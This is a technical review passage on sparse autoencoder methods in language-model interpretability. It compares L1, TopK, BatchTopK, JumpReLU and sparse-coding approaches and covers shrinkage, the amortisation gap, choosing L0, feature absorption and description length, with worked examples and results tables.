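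*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measures shrinkage with a ratio γ, where multiplying an SAE's reconstructions by 1/γ minimizes their error. Without shrinkage, γ is 1. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, trained on neurons in a one-layer language model, γ was below 1 and fell as λ rose. The paper's Gated SAE, which determines which latents are active separately from estimating their strengths, had a γ of about 1.

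In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 dictionary, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether shrinkage fully explains the weakness of the L1 penalty. They kept the active latents selected by trained encoders and re-optimized only the strengths. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, the strengths tended to rise, as the formula predicts. In TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, the changes were smaller and had no overall direction. But correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two designs, so the L1 SAEs must also have had a worse dictionary or selected worse sets of latents.

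The L1 penalty also has a loophole if directions can have any length. Suppose the latent's direction has length c, so that an activation a contributes strength ca to the reconstruction. Minimizing (x − ca)² + λa now gives ca = x − λ/(2c). The table shows the result for x = 1 and λ = 0.4.

| Length of direction | Activation | Reconstructed strength | Penalty | Weakest signal that activates the latent |
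|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.98 | 0.039 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.00998 | 0.998 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Longer directions lower both the error and the penalty, so training tends to lengthen them. This eliminates shrinkage but also sparsity, because weaker and weaker signals activate the latents. Researchers therefore usually fix the length of each direction at one.

### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

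Gao and colleagues adapted TopK from the k-sparse autoencoder of 2013. TopK needs no sparsity penalty, so it avoids shrinkage, and the researcher chooses L0 directly. Training minimizes reconstruction error, usually with an extra term to revive dead latents.

BatchTopK applies the same rule to a batch. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n inputs. With k = 32 and their batches of 4,096 inputs, this leaves 131,072 active entries to divide among the inputs. The code for an input then depends on the other inputs in its batch, which would be awkward for studying a single text. Bussmann et al. therefore switch to a fixed threshold after training, which they set by taking the smallest surviving activation in each batch and averaging over many batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK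 with a fixed threshold in the same way. With a fixed threshold, the average L0 stays near k only if new inputs resemble those used to set it.

A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and leaves any pre-activation above it unchanged. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) writes the training objective as

‖x − x̂‖² + λL0

so each active latent costs λ, however strong it is. For our single latent, setting a = x costs λ and setting a = 0 costs x². The latent should therefore be active when x exceeds √λ, and its activation should then be exactly x. With λ = 0.04 the cut-off is 0.2, the same as in the L1 example, but a strength of 1 stays at 1.

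Neither L0 nor a jump at a threshold provides a gradient for training. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) handles this with straight-through estimators, which keep the jump when computing the SAE's output but substitute an artificial gradient near the jump when adjusting the thresholds.

#### One example through all four

Suppose a dictionary has five perpendicular directions of length one, and the pre-activations for an input equal the true strengths. Input A has pre-activations (2.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5) and input B has (1.0, 0.4, 0.1, −0.3, −0.6). L1 uses λ = 0.4, so training has lowered every positive value by 0.2. TopK and BatchTopK use k = 2, and the batch contains only A and B. The JumpReLU thresholds are (0.5, 0.5, 1.0, 0.2, 0.5).

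| Method | Code for A | Code for B | L0 for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no penalty | (2.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0) | (1.0, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0) | 4, 3 |
| ReLU with L1 | (1.8, 1.0, 0.7, 0.1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 4, 2 |
| TopK | (2.0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0) | (1.0, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 2, 2 |
| BatchTopK | (2.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0, 0) | (1.0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 3, 1 |
| JumpReLU | (2.0, 1.2, 0, 0.3, 0) | (1.0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 3, 1 |

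Only TopK gives every input the same L0. TopK drops the 0.9 from A and keeps the 0.4 from B, while BatchTopK keeps the 0.9 and drops the 0.4. JumpReLU drops the 0.9 but keeps the 0.3, because latent 4 has a lower threshold than latent 3. If A had shared its batch with an input whose three largest pre-activations were 3.0, 2.5 and 2.2, BatchTopK would have kept only the 2.0 from A.

Strictly speaking, TopK is also the only one of the four that imposes population sparseness on each input. The others limit total activity over many inputs. A limit on mean L0 also limits mean firing density, so it doesn't determine how the activity is arranged. For example, BatchTopK with k = 1 would allow the earlier full-row table, in which one input activates all four latents and the other three inputs activate none.

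### What each method assumes about the data

TopK activates k latents on every input, as if every input contained the same number of features. Gao and colleagues themselves call this "likely suboptimal" and would rather constrain the average number of active latents. Bussmann and colleagues found that the L0 of a BatchTopK SAE ranged from 1 on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Many of the lowest values came from the token that marks the start of each text, which carries little information. TopK would have activated k latents on that token too.

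BatchTopK avoids this assumption, but it ranks activations by size across inputs, so an activation of 2 counts the same wherever it occurs. If some activation vectors are much longer than others, they can take up a large share of the batch's active latents just because of their length. Scaling all vectors to the same length first, as Gao and colleagues do, would reduce this problem.

Lubana and colleagues describe the difference between TopK and BatchTopK in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which act as penalties on active latents. TopK adjusts the penalty for each input so that exactly k latents are active. BatchTopK uses one penalty for the whole batch, so an input with many strong activations has more active latents.

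JumpReLU assumes that each latent has a threshold, the same for every input, below which its activation is noise. This seems reasonable when some directions suffer more interference than others, since those directions can be given higher thresholds. The drawback, which L1 shares, is that nobody can set L0 in advance. To get L0 near 16, 32 and 64 on GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues needed penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008. On Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, they needed 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001. None of these methods determines how large L0 should be.

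### Reconstruction at equal L0

Researchers usually compare these methods by their reconstruction error at the same L0. Gao and colleagues found that, with 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower error than ReLU with L1 and was about as good as Gated SAEs. Its advantage over L1 grew with the size of the dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues then reported that JumpReLU beat both Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every L0, but L0 = 16 was the only setting where feeding its reconstructions back into the model harmed the model's predictions less than feeding in JumpReLU's.

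New designs tend to perform best in the papers that introduce them, and the comparisons are less exact than they look. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the JumpReLU paper selected the SAEs closest to a target L0 from a range of training runs, so the SAEs it compared differed noticeably in sparsity. The gap between L1 and the newer methods is better established than the ranking among the newer methods.

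In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) made the shape of the activation function learnable. They replaced the fixed function in trained SAEs with a ratio of two polynomials. All latents share its 18 coefficients and two scales. Starting from ReLU, the function developed a smooth jump near zero, much like the one built into JumpReLU.

For an SAE trained with an L1 penalty on Pythia-160m, changing the activation function cut the error by 35% with L0 unchanged at about 122. Training the SAE further without changing the function cut the error by only 2%, so most of the gain came from the function's new shape. The same change reduced the error of a JumpReLU SAE by 2% and that of a TopK SAE by 5%, which suggests that both methods already avoid most of the error that a better activation function can remove.

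A lower error at the same L0 does not guarantee a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an unlimited number of latents cover all possible activation vectors so densely that one latent per input could reconstruct any vector perfectly. This dictionary would contain no information about the structure of the data. On Pythia-160m, the better reconstruction of Yin and colleagues' new SAE made almost no difference to classifiers using all the latents, which were 93.71% accurate with the new SAE and 93.69% accurate with the ReLU SAE it came from.

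### Soft penalties before a TopK selection

TopK removed the need for a sparsity penalty, but it also left the activations outside the top k unconstrained. In input A above, latent 3 has an activation of 0.9 that the selection discards. Since nothing discourages the latent from responding to inputs like A, it may enter the top k on other inputs where it has no clear meaning. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, therefore add a penalty to the activations before the selection. They tested two versions:

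- The off-support penalty adds up the activations that TopK discards. For input A with k = 2, it is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2.
- The ratio penalty is the L1/L2 ratio of all the activations before the selection. For input A, it is 4.4/2.52, or about 1.75.

The ratio does not depend on scale, so training cannot lower it by shrinking the whole code. Both penalties apply only to latents that reach the top k on at least one input in the batch. The figures for input A therefore assume that latents 3 and 4 reach the top k on some other input in the batch.

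Jacquier and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on activation vectors from three vision models: CLIP, SigLIP2 and a ViT trained to classify images. They used images from ImageNet and Open Images, set k to 32, 64 or 128, and ran each setting with three random seeds. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images that activate a latent, with more weight on strong activations. The table gives results for k = 64, and each cell lists plain TopK, the off-support penalty and the ratio penalty, in that order.

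| Model and images | Mean monosemanticity | Share of variance explained | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.464 / 0.505 / 0.483 | 0.824 / 0.824 / 0.826 | 4 / 1 / 12 |
| CLIP, Open Images | 0.386 / 0.424 / 0.401 | 0.758 / 0.759 / 0.767 | 2 / 1 / 10 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 0.576 / 0.591 / 0.575 | 0.827 / 0.828 / 0.830 | 200 / 158 / 238 |
| SigLIP2, Open Images | 0.519 / 0.545 / 0.522 | 0.752 / 0.753 / 0.759 | 140 / 83 / 254 |
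| ViT, ImageNet | 0.239 / 0.309 / 0.289 | 0.808 / 0.810 / 0.824 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| ViT, Open Images | 0.129 / 0.217 / 0.195 | 0.704 / 0.706 / 0.720 | 0 / 0 / 1 |

The pattern was similar for the other values of k. The next table gives averages over the six combinations of model and images, in the same order.

| k | Mean monosemanticity | Share of variance explained | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
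| 32 | 0.43 / 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.728 / 0.729 / 0.739 | 69 / 70 / 92 |
| 64 | 0.39 / 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.779 / 0.780 / 0.788 | 58 / 41 / 86 |
| 128 | 0.35 / 0.38 / 0.36 | 0.823 / 0.824 / 0.828 | 32 / 14 / 43 |

The off-support penalty raised monosemanticity in all 18 settings and left reconstruction almost unchanged. The ratio penalty raised monosemanticity less, but slightly improved reconstruction in every setting. Standard deviations across seeds were at most 0.003 for mean monosemanticity, so most of the gains are larger than chance would explain. However, the ratio penalty made almost no difference for SigLIP2 on ImageNet.

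The off-support penalty usually reduced the number of dead latents at k = 64 and 128, with the largest drop, from 69 to 9, for SigLIP2 on Open Images at k = 128. The ratio penalty did not reduce the number in any setting. Jacquier and colleagues explain that this penalty concentrates activity on fewer latents, so some are selected less often. Pushing harder for population sparseness can therefore reduce dispersal somewhat, though even 254 dead latents are only 3% of the dictionary.

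Restricting the penalties to latents used in the batch was essential. A latent outside the top k on every input gets no signal from the reconstruction error, so a penalty can only push its activation further down. When Jacquier and colleagues removed the restriction for CLIP on Open Images at k = 32, dead latents rose from 40 to 2,514 with the off-support penalty and from 45 to 801 with the ratio penalty. They also applied an L1 penalty to the selected activations as well as the discarded ones. Reconstruction then worsened much faster as λ rose, and monosemanticity peaked at a lower value, which fits the account of shrinkage above.

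The penalties also affected reconstruction when researchers kept more or fewer than k latents after training. With plain TopK, keeping more than k eventually made reconstruction worse because the SAE had never learned to use the extra latents. Both penalties removed this problem, but only the ratio penalty helped when researchers kept fewer than k.

The study's design favours the new penalties, because Jacquier and colleagues chose λ separately for each setting to give the highest monosemanticity without worse reconstruction, and measured image similarity with the same vision model whose activation vectors the SAE decomposed. They also checked the scores against ImageNet's labels by measuring the share of images activating a latent that belonged to its most common class. For the ViT at k = 32, this share rose from 24% to 38% with the off-support penalty and to 31% with the ratio penalty.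 The improvement is therefore not only due to the similarity score, but no one has shown that it carries over to language models.

### The amortisation gap

All the methods so far compute the code in one step, with the same encoder weights for every input. The alternative is to search for the best code for each input separately, given the dictionary, as Olshausen and Field did with photographs. Researchers call the single-step approach amortised because it spreads the work of training the encoder over many inputs. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code for the same dictionary.

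A small dictionary shows where the gap comes from. Let its four directions in three-dimensional space be

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0.71, 0.71, 0), d₄ = (0, 0, 1)

and let the activation vector be d₁ + 0.5d₄. If the encoder projects the vector onto each direction, the pre-activations are 1, 0, 0.71 and 0.5. TopK with k = 2 then selects latents 1 and 3, although latent 3 is responding only to the overlap between d₃ and d₁. The correct latent 4 loses its place.

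Different encoder weights might fix this case, but not every case. Suppose we want latent 3 of a ReLU SAE to fire when d₃ is present and to stay at zero when only d₁ or only d₂ is present, however strongly. Its encoder weights w must then satisfy w · d₁ ≤ 0 and w · d₂ ≤ 0. Since d₃ = 0.71d₁ + 0.71d₂, we also have w · d₃ ≤ 0, so the latent cannot fire on d₃. A positive offset would not help, because it would make the latent fire on weak inputs along d₁ and d₂.

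O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version. Suppose that up to K of N features are present at once, with K at least 2, and that the network compresses them into fewer than N dimensions but they can still be recovered exactly. An encoder made of one linear step followed by a fixed nonlinear function must then have an amortisation gap. The linear step's output can have no more independent dimensions than the activation vector, and the nonlinear function cannot restore the missing ones.

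O'Neill and Klindt ran experiments with 16 artificial features, three active at a time, compressed into eight dimensions. They found that encoders with an extra layer predicted the true codes better than an SAE's encoder did, and that wider layers improved the predictions further. For GPT-2, they claim only that the latents from more complex encoders were similarly interpretable, which is a weaker claim than the one in Klindt and colleagues' later summary.

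Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on a larger scale in *Beyond SAEs*. They trained TopK SAEs on artificial 768-dimensional activation vectors, each the sum of about 60 random directions that were all equally likely to occur. They then kept each trained dictionary fixed and searched for a better code for every input, still with 60 active latents. In the table, "dictionary match" is the average similarity between true and learned directions, and "code accuracy" is the average correlation between true and inferred activations. Both are 1 for perfect recovery.

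| True directions | Dictionary match | Code accuracy, encoder → search | Variance explained, encoder → search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 → 0.95 | 81% → 92% |
| 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 → 0.67 | 65% → 70% |
| 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 40% → 43% |
| 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 40% → 42% |

With 3,072 directions, the SAE had learned the dictionary almost perfectly, so most of its remaining error came from the encoder. With 9,216 or more, the dictionary was wrong and a better code hardly helped. Searching for better codes only after training is therefore not enough in these harder cases.

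### Matching pursuit and sparse coding

Some researchers have replaced the encoder during training as well. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds an SAE around matching pursuit, a method from signal processing that chooses one latent at a time:

1. Start with a remainder r equal to the activation vector, after subtracting the offset.
2. Project r onto every direction and choose the latent with the largest result.
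3. Add the result to that latent's activation, and subtract the latent's contribution from r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

On the vector d₁ + 0.5d₄, matching pursuit first chooses latent 1, which leaves 0.5d₄. The remainder no longer contains d₁, so the overlap between d₁ and d₃ doesn't affect the next choice, which is latent 4, and the reconstruction is exact. Each step reduces the squared error by (d · r)², where d is the chosen direction and r is the remainder before the step, so the error never rises. Matching pursuit can therefore stop early on simple inputs or continue on complex ones without retraining, and L0 can vary between inputs.

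But matching pursuit can't undo an early mistake. For the vector d₁ + 0.5d₂, or (1, 0.5, 0), the largest projection is 1.06, onto d₃. Subtracting it leaves (0.25, −0.25, 0). The next step selects latent 1 and leaves an error of 0.0625, although latents 1 and 2 together would have reconstructed the vector exactly with the same L0.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* motivates the matching pursuit SAE with concepts that form a hierarchy, such as animals and kinds of animal. A parent concept's direction may be perpendicular to those of its children, while the children's directions overlap with one another. Of the SAEs tested on artificial data with this structure, only the matching pursuit SAE preserved the relations both within and between levels.

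For each input, classical sparse coding adjusts the strengths of all the latents together, in many small steps, to minimize the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. This reduces the amortisation gap but brings back shrinkage. Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, therefore adds a refitting step that keeps the chosen latents and re-estimates their strengths without the L1 penalty. It also penalizes latents that fire together and have very similar directions.

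They tested each addition on Pythia-160m with 12,288 latents, tuning the penalty to keep L0 between 108 and 133.

| Method | Variance explained | Dead latents | Duplicate latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 69% | 9,767 | 2,144 |
| With refitting | 92% | 0 | 3,191 |
| With similarity penalty | 72% | 8,652 | 239 |
| With both (ConSDL) | 93% | 0 | 0 |

Shrinkage here made the activations too small, and because the dictionary was learned from these shrunken codes, most of its latents died. On CLIP, plain sparse coding produced no dead latents but 9,270 duplicates, so removing the encoder is not enough to give a good dictionary.

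On artificial data, ConSDL recovered the true directions and codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where TopK failed. Its advantage on real models was smaller. Choi and colleagues compared it with six kinds of SAE at L0 near 32, 64 and 128, and found that its reconstruction was about as good but its results were more consistent between training runs. They also tested how well the single most informative latent could classify inputs, using dictionaries with 12,288 latents and L0 near 128. Higher scores are better, but the image and text tasks use different scales.

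| Method | CLIP | DINOv2 | Pythia-160m | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| TopK | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| BatchTopK | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Matching pursuit did relatively well on images but was clearly worst on text, and ConSDL was well ahead only on CLIP. These results may differ from those on the artificial data because real activation vectors are not exact sums of a few fixed directions, so a better search for such a sum helps less. Searching for each code takes many steps instead of one, which slows training. Choi and colleagues tested only small models and do not claim that the benefits extend to models with billions of parameters.

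## Whether there is a correct number of active latents

Researchers hold two views of how large L0 should be. One is that raising L0 makes the reconstruction more accurate but the code longer to read, and researchers may pick whatever balance suits them. The other is that the network has a certain number of features active on an average input, and a dictionary trained with a different L0 will contain the wrong latents.

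Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, take the first view. They write that the number of active components is an unknown fact about the data in classical compressed sensing, but "typically a design choice" in interpretability. In one experiment, they tested the adaptive lasso, a version of the L1 penalty that is lighter for latents with strong activity. The data were artificial, made from 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. When the directions overlapped little, the method's L0 stayed close to the true value instead of moving along a trade-off curve. Chaudhry and colleagues consider this a drawback because it leaves researchers less freedom, though it would be an advantage for someone who wants a dictionary to match the data.

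### What happens when L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) defend the second view most fully in *Sparse but Wrong*. They made artificial activation vectors from 50 perpendicular feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. Some features occurred more often than others, and the correlations between features were random. Inputs contained 11 features on average, which is the true L0. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents and an L0 of 5, 11 or 18.

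The SAE recovered all the features with an L0 of 11 and still learned many of them correctly with an L0 of 18. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of several features.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5 as well. On 100,000 samples, its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed latents. Mixing the latents therefore reduced the error that the SAE was trained to minimize. If researchers had compared the two dictionaries by their error at the same L0, as they usually do, they would have rejected the correct one.

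This casts doubt on the usual rankings of TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, most of which are based on comparisons at L0 values between 16 and 128. If language models have more active features than that, a lower error could partly result from more mixing.

A smaller experiment, with five features, shows what the mixtures contain. Each feature was present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which were uncorrelated with one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it limits only the average number of active latents per input. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a component of feature 0, but not of one another's features. The component was negative when the correlation was −0.4, and there was no mixing when the correlation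 was zero. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

Negative components could be common in real dictionaries, because most topics in language tend to exclude each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry with a negative component of Harry Potter. Adding such a latent to a model's activation vector would push the model towards a combination that never occurs in ordinary text. They suspect this is one reason steering with SAEs often disappoints.

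Starting training with too low an L0 can also leave latents wrong after the L0 is raised. The 50-feature SAE learned the correct features when its L0 started at 20 and was lowered to 11 during training, but many of its latents stayed wrong when the L0 started at 2 and was raised to 11.

### Two features and one latent

We can work out the tendency towards mixing by hand. Let f₀ and f₁ be perpendicular unit vectors. Half of the inputs contain f₁ alone and half contain both, always at strength 1. The dictionary has one latent and no offset, and the latent's direction makes an angle θ with f₁, measured towards f₀.

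The best activation is the projection of the input onto the latent's direction. The squared error is then the squared length of the input minus the square of the projection:

error on f₁ alone = 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ

error on both = 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 − sin 2θ

The average of the two is lowest where sin 2θ = 2 cos 2θ, so tan 2θ = 2 and θ is about 32 degrees.

| Angle from f₁ | Error on f₁ alone | Error on both | Average error |
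|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (the true feature) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 32° | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 45° (equal mixture) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a similar result for two latents of which only one may fire. They extend it to any number of features, proving that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when the SAE has no offsets and as many latents as features, and some inputs contain more features than the SAE may activate.

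Both the example and the proof depend on features occurring together, which is different from correlation. In the example, f₁ is present on every input, so its presence can't be correlated with anything, but the latent still tilts. The five-feature experiment instead found no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlation. The paper attributes the sign of the mixing to correlation, but under the formula in its proof, a latent always tilts towards the missing feature because strengths are never negative.

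The offset probably explains this, since a trained SAE has one and the proof leaves it out. In our example, an offset equal to f₁ and a latent along f₀ would reconstruct both inputs exactly. In the five-feature experiment, the offset can supply the average amount of feature 0 that the reconstructions lack. The other latents then only have to correct for feature 0 being more or less common than average when they fire. That correction is zero when the features are uncorrelated and negative when they tend to exclude each other.

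Too few latents can cause an SAE to mix correlated features, as too low an L0 can. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies narrow SAEs, which have fewer latents than there are features. In one test, feature 2 was present on 20% of the inputs that contained feature 1 and on 10% of the others. With a light L1 penalty, the latent for feature 1 picked up part of feature 2. A penalty 100 times as heavy prevented this, because a mixed latent also fires when feature 2 occurs alone, which raises L0 slightly. An SAE with a latent for every feature learned both features correctly. More pressure towards sparsity may therefore do no harm when an SAE has too few latents and the features are weakly correlated.

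### Looking for the correct L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that can be measured without knowing it. If many latents contain a component of the same feature, their directions become more alike. For example, if two latents for perpendicular features each have a component of 0.3 along a third, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.09. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measured the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents. In the 50-feature experiment, this average was lowest at the true L0. JumpReLU SAEs gave much the same result, and their L0 settled near 11 over a wide range of penalties, although nobody had set it directly.

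Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can detect a concept from only a few latents, peaked near 200. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b, the similarity was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Most of the public SAEs they looked up had an L0 below 100.

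An L0 of 200 is also far above 25, the largest number of active latents for which the coherence theorem can guarantee a unique code in a dictionary of this size. If 200 is right, interpretability researchers have to rely on the weaker, average-case results.

The evidence for 200 is suggestive but imprecise. In the Gemma-2-2b layer that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied first, the similarity was almost flat over a long range of L0, and its minimum lay somewhere in that range. They therefore used the "elbow", the point just before the similarity rises sharply, which coincided with the probing peak. In the artificial data, however, the minimum marked the true L0, so the agreement between similarity and probing is less independent than it looks. They acknowledge that the minima can be broad and that the correlation with probing is imperfect, especially at high L0. They recommend the measure mainly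 for ruling out clearly wrong values, alongside other tests.

There may also be no single L0 that suits every latent. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activation vectors onto the latents of a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750, most projections were closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing. But a separate group of projections was above 10, which they take as a sign that other latents had become more mixed. They interpret this to mean that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which can give each latent its own cut-off, did much better on probing at high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs.

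The correct L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the best L0 was near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Even at that L0, the latents contained some of the features that had no latent of their own. The figure of 200 for Gemma-2-2b is therefore at most an estimate for dictionaries of 32,768 latents, and a larger dictionary should need a higher L0.

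### Feature absorption

In the two-feature example, f₀ never occurs without f₁. If we add a second latent but still let only one fire on each input, latent 1 can point along f₁ and latent 2 along f₀ + f₁. Every input then has an exact code with one active latent, but no latent matches f₀, and latent 1 fires on only half of the inputs that contain f₁.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. It occurs when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies starting with S. An L1 penalty leads to it as follows:

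1. Let g be the direction for "starts with S" and s the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length one. The activation vector for "short" is g + s.
2. In a correct dictionary, the general latent points along g and the specific latent along s. Both fire at strength 1 on "short", so their activations add up to 2.
3. Tilt the specific latent towards g, so that it also supplies a share δ of the general feature. The general latent now only has to supply 1 − δ, and the reconstruction is still exact.
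4. The specific latent's direction must keep a length of one, so its activation becomes √(1 + δ²). The activations now add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1.
5. At δ = 1 the general latent is silent on "short". It still fires on other words that start with S, because the specific latent is silent on those.

The encoder can produce this pattern by giving the general latent the weights g − δs. Each step towards full absorption lowers the L1 penalty without raising the error, so even a very light penalty favours absorption. TopK has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of the k places for another latent. If "short" could occur without starting with S, the tilted latent would reconstruct those cases badly, which is why absorption requires the features to form a hierarchy.

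Chanin and colleagues first showed the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an L1 SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 took over feature 0's direction. The other two latents were unaffected.

They then looked for absorption in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, using the task of naming a word's first letter. One latent fired on most words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the feature.

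To check whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues removed the latent and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. It fell far more than when they removed any other latent. After they took out the latent's component along the "starts with S" direction, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect. The model had therefore represented the general feature, even though the latent that seemed to track it did not show this.

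The absorption rate is the share of words counted as absorbed, among those whose first letter a linear classifier identifies correctly. A word counts as absorbed if all the latents for that letter are inactive and a single other latent, pointing partly in the letter's direction, accounts for most of the effect on the model's answer. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in SAEs with a lower L0. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs for other models. The true extent is probably greater, because the measure misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent activates weakly. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that the model has already moved the information to another token.

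The first-letter results do not support an L0 of 200. The best latents for the task came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Latents missed more of the correct words when L0 was lower and fired on more of the wrong words when it was higher. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these averages, because the pattern varied from letter to letter. The test scored one latent per letter, while the probing results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2b came from classifiers that could combine 16. A concept spread over several latents would therefore score poorly on the first-letter test even if the classifiers could detect it well.

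Later designs are meant to remove the incentive for absorption. A Matryoshka SAE trains a series of nested dictionaries, such as the first 100 latents, the first 1,000 and all of them, and each must reconstruct the input on its own. If the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and the one for "short" is not, the general latent has to fire on "short", because nothing else in that dictionary can supply the feature. Chaudhry and colleagues describe two other approaches. One penalizes similar directions, which discourages absorption because a fully absorbed latent has a similarity of 0.71 with the general feature. The other freezes a core set of latents while training the rest.

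### Description length as a criterion

Instead of asking how many features are active, researchers can ask which dictionary describes the activation vectors in the fewest bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending activation vectors to someone in two parts: a code for each vector, and the decoder that turns the codes back into vectors. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so with enough data its length hardly matters. For each vector, the sender has to name the active latents and give their values. There are "m choose k" ways to pick k active latents from m, so naming them takes

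log₂(m choose k) bits

The following table is for a dictionary of 32,768 latents, with 7 bits for each value.

| Active latents | Bits for the names | Bits for the values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 540 | 350 | about 890 |
| 200 | about 1,750 | 1,400 | about 3,150 |

Sending all 2,304 numbers of an activation vector in Gemma-2-2b at the same precision would take 16,128 bits, so both codes compress it considerably.

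Ayonrinde and colleagues use a simpler upper bound, L0 × (B + log₂ m), where B is the number of bits per value. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, it gives 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the activation vector. They also consider the sparsest possible dictionary, with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens and one active at a time. They report 13,993 bits for this case because they multiply the 7 bits for the value by the 1,999 bits that identify the active latent. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin. They acknowledge that it also reconstructs the activation vector less accurately than the two alternatives.

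This last point is a problem for choosing L0. For a fixed dictionary size, a lower L0 always gives a shorter code, and the description length does not include reconstruction error. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore set an acceptable reconstruction error, train SAEs of different sizes that all meet it, and choose the one with the shortest description. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this method cannot pick an L0 for a given dictionary size, because SAEs of the same size with different L0s do not reconstruct equally well.

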